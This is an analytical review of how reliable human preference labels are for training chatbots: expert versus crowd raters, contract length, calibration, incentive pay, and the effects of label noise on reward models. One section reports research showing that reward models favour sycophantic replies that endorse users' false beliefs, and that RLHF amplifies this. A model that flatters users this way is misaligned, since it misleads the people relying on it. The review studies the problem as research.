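Specialists seem to apply a different standard when they judge emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) draws on 200 text conversations in which one person tried to support another who had a problem. Three communication specialists, who also co-wrote the paper, scored the conversations on 21 qualities, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or dismissed the other person's feelings. Crowd workers had scored them on the same qualities.

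The three specialists agreed with each other at a median weighted kappa of 0.58. Two of them had trained together, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree because they share a bias. But all three pairs had similar medians, between 0.54 and 0.60, so the shared training doesn't seem to explain the agreement. The crowd's ratings agreed with the specialists' median rating at only 0.33, compared with 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

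Kumar and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are less reliable than experts or language models. But they don't report how often crowd workers agreed with each other, so the crowd's low agreement with experts could mean either that its ratings were erratic or that crowd workers wanted something different from the responses. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities, and random mistakes would not push nearly all the averages the same way.

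One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The specialists considered this dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but three others cited the same line as an example of validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding.

For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also compared both groups with the people who had received the support. On six of the qualities, crowd workers agreed with the recipients more than the specialists did, with median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11. The researchers suggest that crowd workers and recipients may both have been too generous out of politeness. Even so, a company that wants to predict whether users will feel supported might do better with crowd workers, while one that wants replies to meet a professional standard needs raters who know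 that standard.

### What lay raters miss in a chatbot's reply

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, tested raters on AI responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two raters with clinical training, recruited from a university counselling programme, judged 60 of the replies. Ninety-four US adults from Prolific judged those 60 and 30 more, with about three people judging each reply.

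All the raters looked for three kinds of behaviour: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's account of what happened and who was to blame. The table gives agreement between lay raters as an intraclass correlation, which is usually close to the weighted kappa used for the trained raters.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
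| Agreement between individual lay raters | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lay average against trained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Instances found by both trained raters that a lay majority also found | 86% | 67% | 60% |

The trained raters agreed with each other far more than the lay raters did on soothing and reframing. On endorsing, the uncertainty range for their agreement is 0.04 to 0.64, so the gap could be chance. The study also can't separate the effect of training from that of practice, because each lay rater judged only three replies while each trained rater judged at least 60.

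Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had identified. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies almost equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although across the full set of about 9,000 replies the friend endorsed the user's account more and reframed it less. Training a model on such ratings would do little to encourage replies that question a user's one-sided story. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for instance when someone has treated the user unfairly. So although the trained raters were better at noticing endorsement, the study doesn't show that they would choose the better reply.

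### Three psychiatrists who disagreed

Raters with much more training than crowd workers can still disagree. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to score 360 responses from four AI models to prompts about mental health. The psychiatrists scored eight aspects of safety and quality, using the same instructions and calibrated rubric, but their intraclass correlations ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about ADHD.

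In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their scores by citing different priorities, including safety, keeping the person engaged and cultural background. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from coherent clinical philosophies rather than error, and that averaging the scores would therefore produce a compromise none of the three believed in. That is plausible, but with only three people it is hard to distinguish a clinical philosophy from one person's habits. No lay raters scored the same responses, so the study cannot show whether psychiatrists agree with each other more or less than crowd workers would.

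The scores may also exaggerate how much the psychiatrists would disagree in preference labelling. Some psychiatrists consistently scored lower than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, but two raters whose scores always differ by the same amount would still prefer the same response in every pair. Low correlations can also arise when responses vary little in quality, as with HelpSteer2's coherence scores.

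Chi and colleagues' trained raters may have agreed so much more than the psychiatrists because they recorded whether a reply did particular things, while the psychiatrists judged how safe or good it was. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast within one group of specialists, whose median kappa was 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave but 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. A company that wants consistent labels from experts should therefore ask them, where it can, about specific things a reply does.

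### Questions with right answers

Expertise should help most when a response is simply right or wrong. But studies that compare experts with crowd workers often use the experts' answers as the standard, so the experts can't be found wrong. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of legal work by having lawyers judge pieces of known quality. No crowd workers judged the same pieces, however, so the study doesn't show how much legal training contributed to the lawyers' choices.

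Research on fact-checking comes closer to a direct comparison of the two groups. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared crowd workers' ratings of statements' truthfulness with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers from PolitiFact and RMIT ABC Fact Check. The crowd's combined ratings were higher for statements that the professionals judged more truthful, so the two groups broadly agreed. The crowd workers used a five-point scale while the professionals used six or three levels, which makes it difficult to calculate an error rate.

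In a study of German hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a domain expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd workers' labels. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more (a mean kappa of 0.65) than the workers agreed with each other (0.47). This suggests that everyone had roughly the same idea of hate speech and the expert applied it more carefully, since an expert with a very different standard would probably have agreed with the workers less than they agreed with each other. Another expert might have done worse.

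When crowd workers share the expert's standard but make more mistakes, a company can use several of them in place of one expert. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right 84% of the time. Simpler questions can also help. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), crowd workers sorting comments about software matched the reference labels 55% and 63% of the time in two versions of the task, and 72% of the time in a smaller task that was one step in a sequence.

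Neither remedy works well when most people believe the same wrong thing. Suppose only 30% of crowd workers know that reheating rice may not make it safe, and nobody looks it up. A majority of five would choose the right response only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single worker. In 17% of cases all five would choose the dangerous response, and the company would record perfect agreement.

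## Do short contracts make raters less skilled or less consistent?

Short contracts could lower the quality of labels in several ways. A rater who leaves after two weeks has had less practice than one who stays for six months. The vendor also has less reason to spend money on calibration, which is the practice, feedback and discussion that bring raters to a common standard. Raters who move between projects have to learn new instructions each time. Raters with no prospect of further work gain little by doing the current job well, while those who fear losing the job may rush to meet a time target. Skilled raters may also leave for steadier work.

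A contract's length doesn't determine how much practice raters get or how much they fear losing the work. Practice depends on how long a rater does the same task, and fear depends on whether the work could stop without warning.

The evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of experience, calibration and pay, none of which compared raters on contracts of different lengths. Most of them also used simpler tasks than choosing between two chatbot responses. They give reasons to think a company will find it harder to train short-term raters, check their work and reward them for taking care, but they don't show that short contracts make individual raters worse.

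### Accuracy barely changed with experience

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked those questions and answers. The researchers followed everyone who completed at least 100 tasks and measured accuracy against the majority verdict of other workers.

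| Task | Workers who completed 100 tasks | Median tasks among them | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 349 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 220 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 181 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

An individual's accuracy typically rose or fell by about three points. Speed changed more, with the average time to check one question and answer falling from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. If preference raters behaved the same way, a company that replaced them every few weeks would lose some speed but little accuracy.

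However, preference raters have more to learn. Deciding whether the zebras in a photograph have stripes takes little practice, and people who start at 97.9% can hardly improve. A preference rater has to learn how a project weighs accuracy against tone, and how to find errors in long answers. The study also covers only a few hours of work for most people. At three or four minutes a task, the median worker in the table spent between 9 and 23 hours on the job. The busiest 1% of image describers put in about 45 full working days each, but most of the data can't show whether someone improves between the first month and the sixth.

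Survivor bias is another problem, because between 75% and 95% of workers stopped before their hundredth task (second column of the table). If half of all new workers got steadily more careless and left after 50 tasks, those who reached 100 would still look stable.

Hata and colleagues also found that a worker's average accuracy on the first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks, with an average error of 3.4 points. Guessing that everyone performed at the average gave an error of 6.9 points. Each task required 14 questions with answers, so the first five included 70. The test included only workers who completed at least 200 tasks.

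A vendor might therefore be able to identify good raters on their first day, which would weaken the case for long contracts. This would be harder with preference labels, because even good raters often disagree with the reference answer. A rater who matches it 75% of the time in the long run could easily score from 65% to 85% on 70 comparisons.

### Do workers improve, or do the weak ones leave?

Another study seems to show that experience helps. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether one text was factually consistent with another. This task is closer to preference labelling because it requires careful reading. Workers who completed more annotations did better on average, although the work was generally poor. Workers who judged the same item agreed about 60% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.07.

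The two findings are compatible, because Hata and colleagues followed the same people over time while Nahum and colleagues compared different people. Suppose half the workers are right 60% of the time, the other half 80%, and nobody improves. If the weaker workers stop after five annotations and the stronger ones do 50, workers with at least ten annotations will average 80%, compared with 70% for the whole group. Something like this may have happened in Nahum and colleagues' study, since the researchers reviewed the annotations and gave rejected items to someone else. The result is a reason to keep experienced workers, but it doesn't show that a longer contract would make a weak worker good.

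Hata and colleagues observed workers leaving in this way in an experiment with 1,134 people. Everyone checked descriptions of images, with a few test items mixed in. To have their work accepted, some workers needed to get 96% of their last 30 test items right, while others needed 70%. Within each group, about half could see their score and the standard, and the rest learned only whether the researchers had accepted their work. Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four conditions, and did not differ significantly between them.

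The standard did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96% accuracy, 200 stopped after their score fell below it. The standard allowed only one mistake in 30, so a worker who gets 95% of items right in the long run would be below it about 45% of the time. Good workers must have left as well as bad ones. A vendor that drops raters for missing a very high accuracy target could also lose skilled people, whatever the length of their contracts.

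There is less evidence on frequent changes of task. When Google's annotators switched to a new screen for comparing summaries, their agreement dropped, and lack of practice seemed to explain only part of the drop. If every new project caused a similar drop, raters who changed projects each week would spend much of their time below their usual level of agreement.

### Three students who agreed less and less

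In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, in seven batches over ten weeks. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. Their kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, which with five options means agreement fell from about 94% to 68%. Survivor bias cannot explain this fall, because the same three students did all the work.

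Some of the evidence suggests fatigue or lost interest. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, possibly because they were no longer thinking about each tweet. The sharpest fall came in a batch that coincided with university tests and deadlines. The students also got faster, but the tweets they disagreed on were not the ones they had labelled fastest.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet:

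| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly. This does not explain the top of the table well, because kappa was already down to 0.80 when the gap was between a minute and an hour, and people's energy and standards rarely change that quickly. The students may sometimes have sat together and discussed the tweets, although the paper describes their work as independent and the software hid each student's labels from the others.

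Discussion would have raised agreement most in the early batches, when the students usually labelled a tweet on the same day. In the last batch, they labelled the same tweet over 20 days apart on average. The later figures might therefore be closer to the students' real level of agreement, and their work may not have got worse. The study suggests that a long project could harm judgement, but it isn't strong evidence that it does.

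OpenAI's summary project gives some evidence in the other direction. It kept its good raters throughout, and a check for drift found little change in the group's average preferences. However, those raters received regular feedback, which the Setswana students apparently did not after their initial training. Individual raters could also have drifted in opposite directions without changing the average.

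### Does calibration carry over to new items?

The most striking evidence for calibration comes from the same OpenAI project, where researchers reached 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed, up from 73%. Nahum and colleagues saw a similar rise, from 75.7% to 93.2%, when two of them, acting as experts, judged 222 items separately and then discussed their disagreements.

In both cases, people agreed about items they had just discussed. This shows that discussion can settle many disagreements, but not that the same people would agree more often on the next item without discussing it. Whether they would depends on what they learned. Someone who learns that an invented fact counts for more than clumsy wording can use that rule again, whereas hearing that one summary contains an invented date doesn't help them judge the next summary.

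Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, came closer to testing this. Seven trainees in clinical psychology scored chatbots' replies to people seeking mental health support, for example on how directive a reply was. They then attended a workshop about their disagreements and scored a different set of replies. Six moved 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points closer to labels that three experts had agreed on. The seventh moved 0.9 points further away, and the researchers left that person out of the final panel. The average gain was 4.6 points for the six who stayed and 3.8 for all seven.

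The study had no control group that skipped the workshop, so some of the gain may have come from practice or an easier second set of replies. The two sets together came from only ten conversation turns, so they probably differed in difficulty. The true effect of the workshop could be larger or smaller than four points. Participants also scored particular qualities, whereas preference raters must also weigh such qualities against each other.

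Contract length matters because the cost of calibrating raters is largely fixed. Badawi and colleagues spent $1,500 on training and reliability workshops for their reviewers and $6,528 on the main round of scoring, or 23 cents on training for every dollar of scoring. If the same reviewers had done ten times as much scoring, training would have cost about 2 cents per dollar, whereas hiring and training a new panel for each round would have kept it at 23 cents. If calibration does improve judgement, a company that uses short contracts will either pay more for the same quality or, as seems more likely, calibrate less.

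### Paying for care that the company cannot see

Even a well-trained rater may not make an effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem with a principal–agent model, which economists use when one party (the principal, here the company) pays another (the agent, here the rater) for work whose quality it can't observe directly. The paper uses "contract" to mean a pay rule and doesn't study how long raters are employed.

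In the model, a rater chooses what share of comparisons to judge carefully, written η (the Greek letter eta), and picks at random on the rest. Taking care costs effort, and each further increase in η costs more than the last. The company sees the labels but not η, so it checks a sample of them and ties pay to the result. It can compare the rater's choice with an expert's, or show the rater the same comparison twice and see whether the two choices match. Either way, the probability of passing a check is

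P(pass) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how much the check reveals about the rater's care. Liu and colleagues use c = 0.98 for repeated comparisons in their main simulations, so a fully careful rater passes 99% of the time and one who always guesses passes 50% of the time. Expert checks reveal less. If careful raters match the expert on 73% of comparisons, c is 0.46.

To see how pay affects effort, suppose a rater would need 18η² dollars to make up for the effort of judging a batch, where η is the share of comparisons judged with care. This is the cost function from Liu and colleagues' simulations, with one unit set to $100. The rater would then need $18 for judging every comparison with care and $4.50 for judging half of them with care. The company pays a fixed base plus up to $60, in proportion to the share of repeats the rater passes.

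Raising η by one percentage point always adds about 29 cents to the rater's expected pay (60 × 0.98 / 2 × 0.01). The extra effort costs 36η cents, which increases with η. A rater who cares only about average pay will raise η until the two amounts are equal, at η = 0.82. That rater judges 82% of comparisons carefully and passes 90% of the repeats.

| Maximum pay that depends on checks | Share judged carefully, checked with repeats | Share judged carefully, checked by an expert |
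|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 0% |
| $20 | 27% | 13% |
| $40 | 54% | 26% |
| $60 | 82% | 38% |

A company could instead pay one bonus to anyone who passes at least 16 of 20 repeats. Under the same assumptions about effort, a rater offered a $20 bonus would judge about 76% of comparisons carefully. A rater offered $10 would judge almost none carefully, because the chance of winning the bonus wouldn't be worth the effort.

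The first row of the table is too pessimistic because it is based on the assumption that raters take care only when paid for it. The workers in Hata and colleagues' experiment stayed above 93% accuracy even when they could see that 70% was enough.

The model is relevant to short contracts if raters also dislike unpredictable pay. With only a few checks, luck strongly affects what a rater earns, so the company has to pay extra for the risk or offer a weaker incentive. Liu and colleagues prove that when pay is proportional to the results, the company's resulting loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by about three quarters. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the same change cuts it by only a little more than half.

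Short jobs leave few judgements for checking a rater's work. HelpSteer3's raters averaged roughly 20 to 30 judgements each, so repeating 8% of them would give about two repeats per person. Checking raters against experts would take far more judgements. Liu and colleagues found that even an ideal expert-based test needed 100–500 judgements to separate careful raters from careless ones with reasonable confidence on three of the four datasets they examined.

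The model covers a single batch of work, so it leaves out the prospect of future work, which may matter more than a bonus. Suppose careless work raises the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, and the job pays $100 a week more than the rater could earn elsewhere. With ten weeks left, carelessness costs the rater an expected $100. With one week left, it costs $10. A long contract therefore gives raters an incentive to take care, but only if they believe good work will keep them employed. That incentive mostly disappears when projects stop for reasons unrelated to quality, as many of Mercor's did.

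Liu and colleagues tested their pay rules only on simulated raters. The careless rater in their simulations picks at random, which makes carelessness easy to detect. A real careless rater might always choose the longer response, and so give the same answer whenever a comparison is repeated. Paying for consistency alone could reward that shortcut.

### Fear and stress

Raters with insecure jobs might also judge differently even if they take just as much care. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that raters under sustained stress come to prefer responses that comfort users and validate their feelings. The paper describes how this could be tested but reports no data from raters. Its evidence that the work is stressful comes mainly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material.

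Stress that affects many raters in the same way would do more damage than random mistakes. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, 20% of labels come from raters under stress, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. This raises the share of all labels favouring such responses by three percentage points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce that increase, whereas random mistakes would tend to cancel out. Nobody has measured the real figures.

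The proposed pilot study would look for comforting language in three successive versions of one openly available model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that this could not show whether stressed raters had caused any difference between the versions. A direct test would need records of what each rater had seen and chosen over time, which outsiders don't have.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't clearly count against short contracts. Its first prediction is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with their total exposure to distressing content, which would make long contracts worse than short ones for labelling such material. Worry about losing the job could have the opposite effect, but the paper offers no way to compare the two effects.

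### What short contracts make possible

Some of the best raters may be available only for short jobs. A practising civil rights attorney is unlikely to give up a career to rate chatbot answers, and a project may need one for only a week. If companies offered only long contracts, they would have fewer specialists to choose from.

Bringing in new raters also limits the influence of any one person's taste, which was large in Anthropic's early data. New raters don't necessarily agree with each other less, either. InstructGPT's held-out raters agreed with each other slightly more often than its regular raters did, though the held-out raters may have seen easier comparisons.

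People who do the same task for a long time can also fall into habits. In Hata and colleagues' data, workers' questions became more alike over time, and the share of distinct word pairs in them fell from 61% to 54%. About 7% of the people describing images ended up writing much the same sentences for almost any picture. Those sentences were often true, so an accuracy check would not have caught the problem. A preference rater who settles on a rule such as "choose the one with more detail" would look very consistent and be similarly hard to detect.

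These are good arguments for limiting how long one person works on one task, but weaker ones for insecure employment. A vendor could retain a lawyer for a few hours a month over a year, or move a permanent employee to a new project every month. Either arrangement would provide specialist knowledge or a fresh perspective without losing what the rater had learned about the company's standards. It would cost the vendor more, because it would have to pay raters between projects.

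### An experiment that would isolate contract length

Comparing existing short-term and long-term raters would not settle the question, because different people choose different contracts and vendors keep the raters they like. A researcher would need to recruit people willing to accept any of the terms on offer and only then assign them at random to three groups:

| Group | Who does the work | What raters are promised |
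|---|---|---|
| Secure | The same people for 12 weeks | 12 weeks of work |
| Renewed | The same people for 12 weeks | One week at a time, with no promise of more |
| Rotating | New people each week | One week, with no promise of more |

All three groups would have the same hourly pay, instructions, time limits and initial training. The secure and renewed groups would get equal practice, so a difference between them would show the effect of job security. The renewed and rotating groups would start on identical terms, so a difference in week 12 would mainly show the effect of experience. The researcher could separate the effects of practice and calibration by giving half of each group a weekly session to discuss difficult cases.

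In weeks 1, 6 and 12, every rater would judge the same new set of comparisons. The researcher would plant errors in some of them to measure accuracy, and show others again three days later with the responses' positions swapped to measure consistency. The researcher would also pay people who left early to take the remaining tests, because otherwise a group that lost its weakest raters would appear to have improved.

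The experiment would be large but affordable. Suppose raters average 75% accuracy on 100 planted errors, and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of six points, as it did among Hata and colleagues' question writers. About 95 people per group would then give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The rotating group needs new people for each test, so the total would be close to 500. At five minutes per comparison and $20 an hour, judging the planted errors would cost about $150,000, and the repeats would add to that. Raters could spend the rest of the 12 weeks on ordinary labelling that the company would have paid for anyway.

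## What do unreliable labels do to a model, and how can they be corrected?

More labels can average out random errors, such as a wrong click or a mistake the next rater would catch. But if most raters share a bias or false belief, more labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

### What a majority of three can fix

OpenAI's summary project gives an idea of how much random error a few extra labels could remove. Its raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each rater finds it with the same probability p, and raters make mistakes independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

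P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72% gives a p of about 0.83. A majority of three raters is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

If each rater is right 83% of the time, a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time and a majority of five about 96%. Stiennon and colleagues could only compare the majority's choice with researchers' choices, because nobody knows which summaries were truly better. If a researcher is also right 83% of the time, the researcher and a majority of three should agree in 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%, of cases. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

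The result counts against a rival explanation, that raters are unanimous on 44% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest. Such raters would also agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would match a researcher no more often than a single rater would.

The calculation doesn't show that a right answer exists, though. Suppose 83% of people sincerely prefer one summary in each pair and 17% prefer the other, with different people in the minority each time. All the numbers above would be the same, but the majority vote would be overriding the minority's taste instead of correcting mistakes. The calculation also can't reveal an error that raters and researchers share.

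### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Researchers usually measure the effect of random error by adding errors to labels on purpose. Wu trained two small reward models on Anthropic's published comparisons, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in up to half of the comparisons. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although it changed its choice in 11% of them. With 30% swapped, it was still right more than 61% of the time.

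The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank faster. In the smaller model it halved with about 16% of labels swapped, and in the larger one with about 33%. The smaller gap is less worrying than changes in which response scores highest. Halving every score doesn't cause those changes, and in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which a developer can adjust. Accuracy is a poor way to detect those changes because the test labels contain errors too. The participants in Wu's human experiment matched Anthropic's existing labels only 56% of the time.

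Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Swapping half the labels leaves no information in them, so the picks were no better than random. Yet the reward model's scores for its picks kept rising as the number of responses increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the method was working.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs have them. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in quality, the smaller model changed 40% of its choices, compared with 23% when the clearest pairs were reversed. Raters do err most on close pairs, but the experiment exaggerates the danger because it reversed all of them, whereas even raters choosing at random would reverse only half.

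*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder test, in which labels in HelpSteer2 were replaced with random ones instead of reversed. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the labels were random. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so this is roughly equivalent to reversing a quarter of all the labels. Shifting the strength of preferences, as when a rater confuses "better" with "slightly better", did little harm, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%.

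Unreliable labels may harm the language model more than the reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in reversed labels can cut a model's win rate by 30%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) offers the explanation that the reward model memorises some of the errors and reinforcement learning then amplifies them by steering the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates.

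### Bias that survives unlimited data

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised reward model with unlimited comparisons, which removes random error. If raters favour replies that endorse a user's false belief, the reward model still learns to favour them, and training makes such replies more common.

A few cases in which raters firmly reject a falsehood can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer it, because the strength of their preferences matters as well as the direction. Whether the reward model scores agreement or correction higher overall depends on the average log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer a reply that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it. Suppose P is 55% in nine pairs and 5% in a tenth, where the false belief is dangerous and obvious. The log-odds are about +0.2 in each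 of the nine and −2.9 in the tenth, so the average is negative and the reward model scores corrections higher overall.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score replies higher for agreeing with a user's mistake. They wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made a language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers didn't trace the scores back to raters, and a reward model might also favour a false reply because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

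Training can amplify even a small bias in the labels. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothetical case of stressed raters, the share of labels favouring comforting replies rises by three percentage points. If the two replies were otherwise equal, this would add about 0.12 to the gap between their scores. In theory, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. OpenAI's final summary models used a penalty of 0.05, which would turn even odds into about 11 to 1. Actual training only approximates this optimum, so the effect would probably be smaller.

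Shared working conditions can also make random error average out more slowly. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters (1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)). These numbers are an illustration from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

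A company that has identified a shared bias can correct it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief, and they calculate the smallest deduction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The method requires software that reliably recognises such replies, and they have not tested the calculated deduction in training.

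### More labels, or fewer bad ones?

Money spent on extra labels for one comparison could instead pay for labelling new ones. In a simple model of learning, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of wrong labels. At the 17% error rate estimated for OpenAI's raters, 30,000 comparisons with one label each are equivalent to about 13,000 with perfect labels. For the same money, 10,000 comparisons with three labels each are equivalent to only about 7,000. Stiennon and colleagues were therefore probably right to collect only one label for most training comparisons. Several labels make more sense for gold items, because a good rater could lose the job if the reference answer is wrong.

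The same reasoning helps to explain why dropping weaker raters did not improve OpenAI's reward model. If most raters are right 83% of the time and every label counts equally, adding another rater helps if that person is right more than about 67% of the time. Someone who is right 70% of the time helps slightly, and someone who is right 60% of the time does slight harm. OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest raters, so most of the others were probably above the threshold. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were also less useful than the rest, but keeping them was better than discarding them. Filtering can introduce bias if the people removed have different standards, as may have happened with the less consistent participants in the study of harm ratings.

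Some newer methods keep every label but give less weight to suspicious ones. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a task in which the model had to answer with only a number from 1 to 14. The response labelled as better began with the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. The method estimated only about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

These methods are easiest to test with artificial errors. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, compares corrections after reversing 20% or 40% of labels at random. Real errors depend on the item, so *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates the chance of a reversed label separately for each pair, from features of the text. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* still calls handling item-dependent errors an open problem. Like checks for raters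 in the minority, these methods can also penalise raters for knowing more than the others.

### Should companies keep only the comparisons people agree on?

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four reward models, each on a different set of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summary data. One set had the highest agreement between raters, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels and one was chosen at random. The model trained on the spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement set was the least accurate.

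High agreement often means one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs may not learn finer distinctions. In one pair, all 22 votes went to the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In another, the summaries of a question about a road trip were similar and got 11 votes each.

The researchers also checked how well each reward model's scores matched expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, with 1 being a perfect match.

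| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor recommend training on comparisons with a range of agreement levels. But the model trained on the spread set was poor at recognising factual consistency, and the model trained on the random set had the best average across the four qualities. The two sets had similar mixes of agreement levels, so some of the difference between their results may be due to chance. The results are a good reason not to train only on contested comparisons, but a weaker reason to select a particular mix.

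### Learning from the disagreement itself

A reward model can also use disagreement to learn how strong a preference is. The method in *ResponseRank* sorts comparisons by a sign of strength, then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to those with stronger preferences. On MultiPref, the researchers tried three such signs:

| Sign of a strong preference | Change in accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
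|---|---|
| Raters agree with each other | +3.0 points |
| Rater says the preference is clear, not slight | +0.6 points, could be chance |
| Rater answers quickly | No benefit |

Response time may have failed because MultiPref's raters also had to explain their choices and judge several separate qualities, so the time they took was a poor guide to the main decision. When it used agreement between raters instead, the method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. This saves money only if the company already has several labels for each comparison. The study didn't test whether spreading the same number of labels over more comparisons would have worked better.

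Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models tend to choose a clear winner even when raters are divided, on both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained an alternative that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. On MultiPref, it predicted raters' choices as accurately as an ordinary model (66.4% against 66.3%) and was better at recognising divided comparisons, though it still missed a lot of disagreement. Given one divided comparison and one with high agreement, it would rank the divided one as more contentious 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

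*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) goes further and trains several reward models, each with its own consistent way of scoring answers. If 70% of raters prefer the short answer about necklaces, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The paper proves that a small group of reward models can match raters' preferences closely on average. A company could then train a language model on each reward model and offer users a choice of answers.

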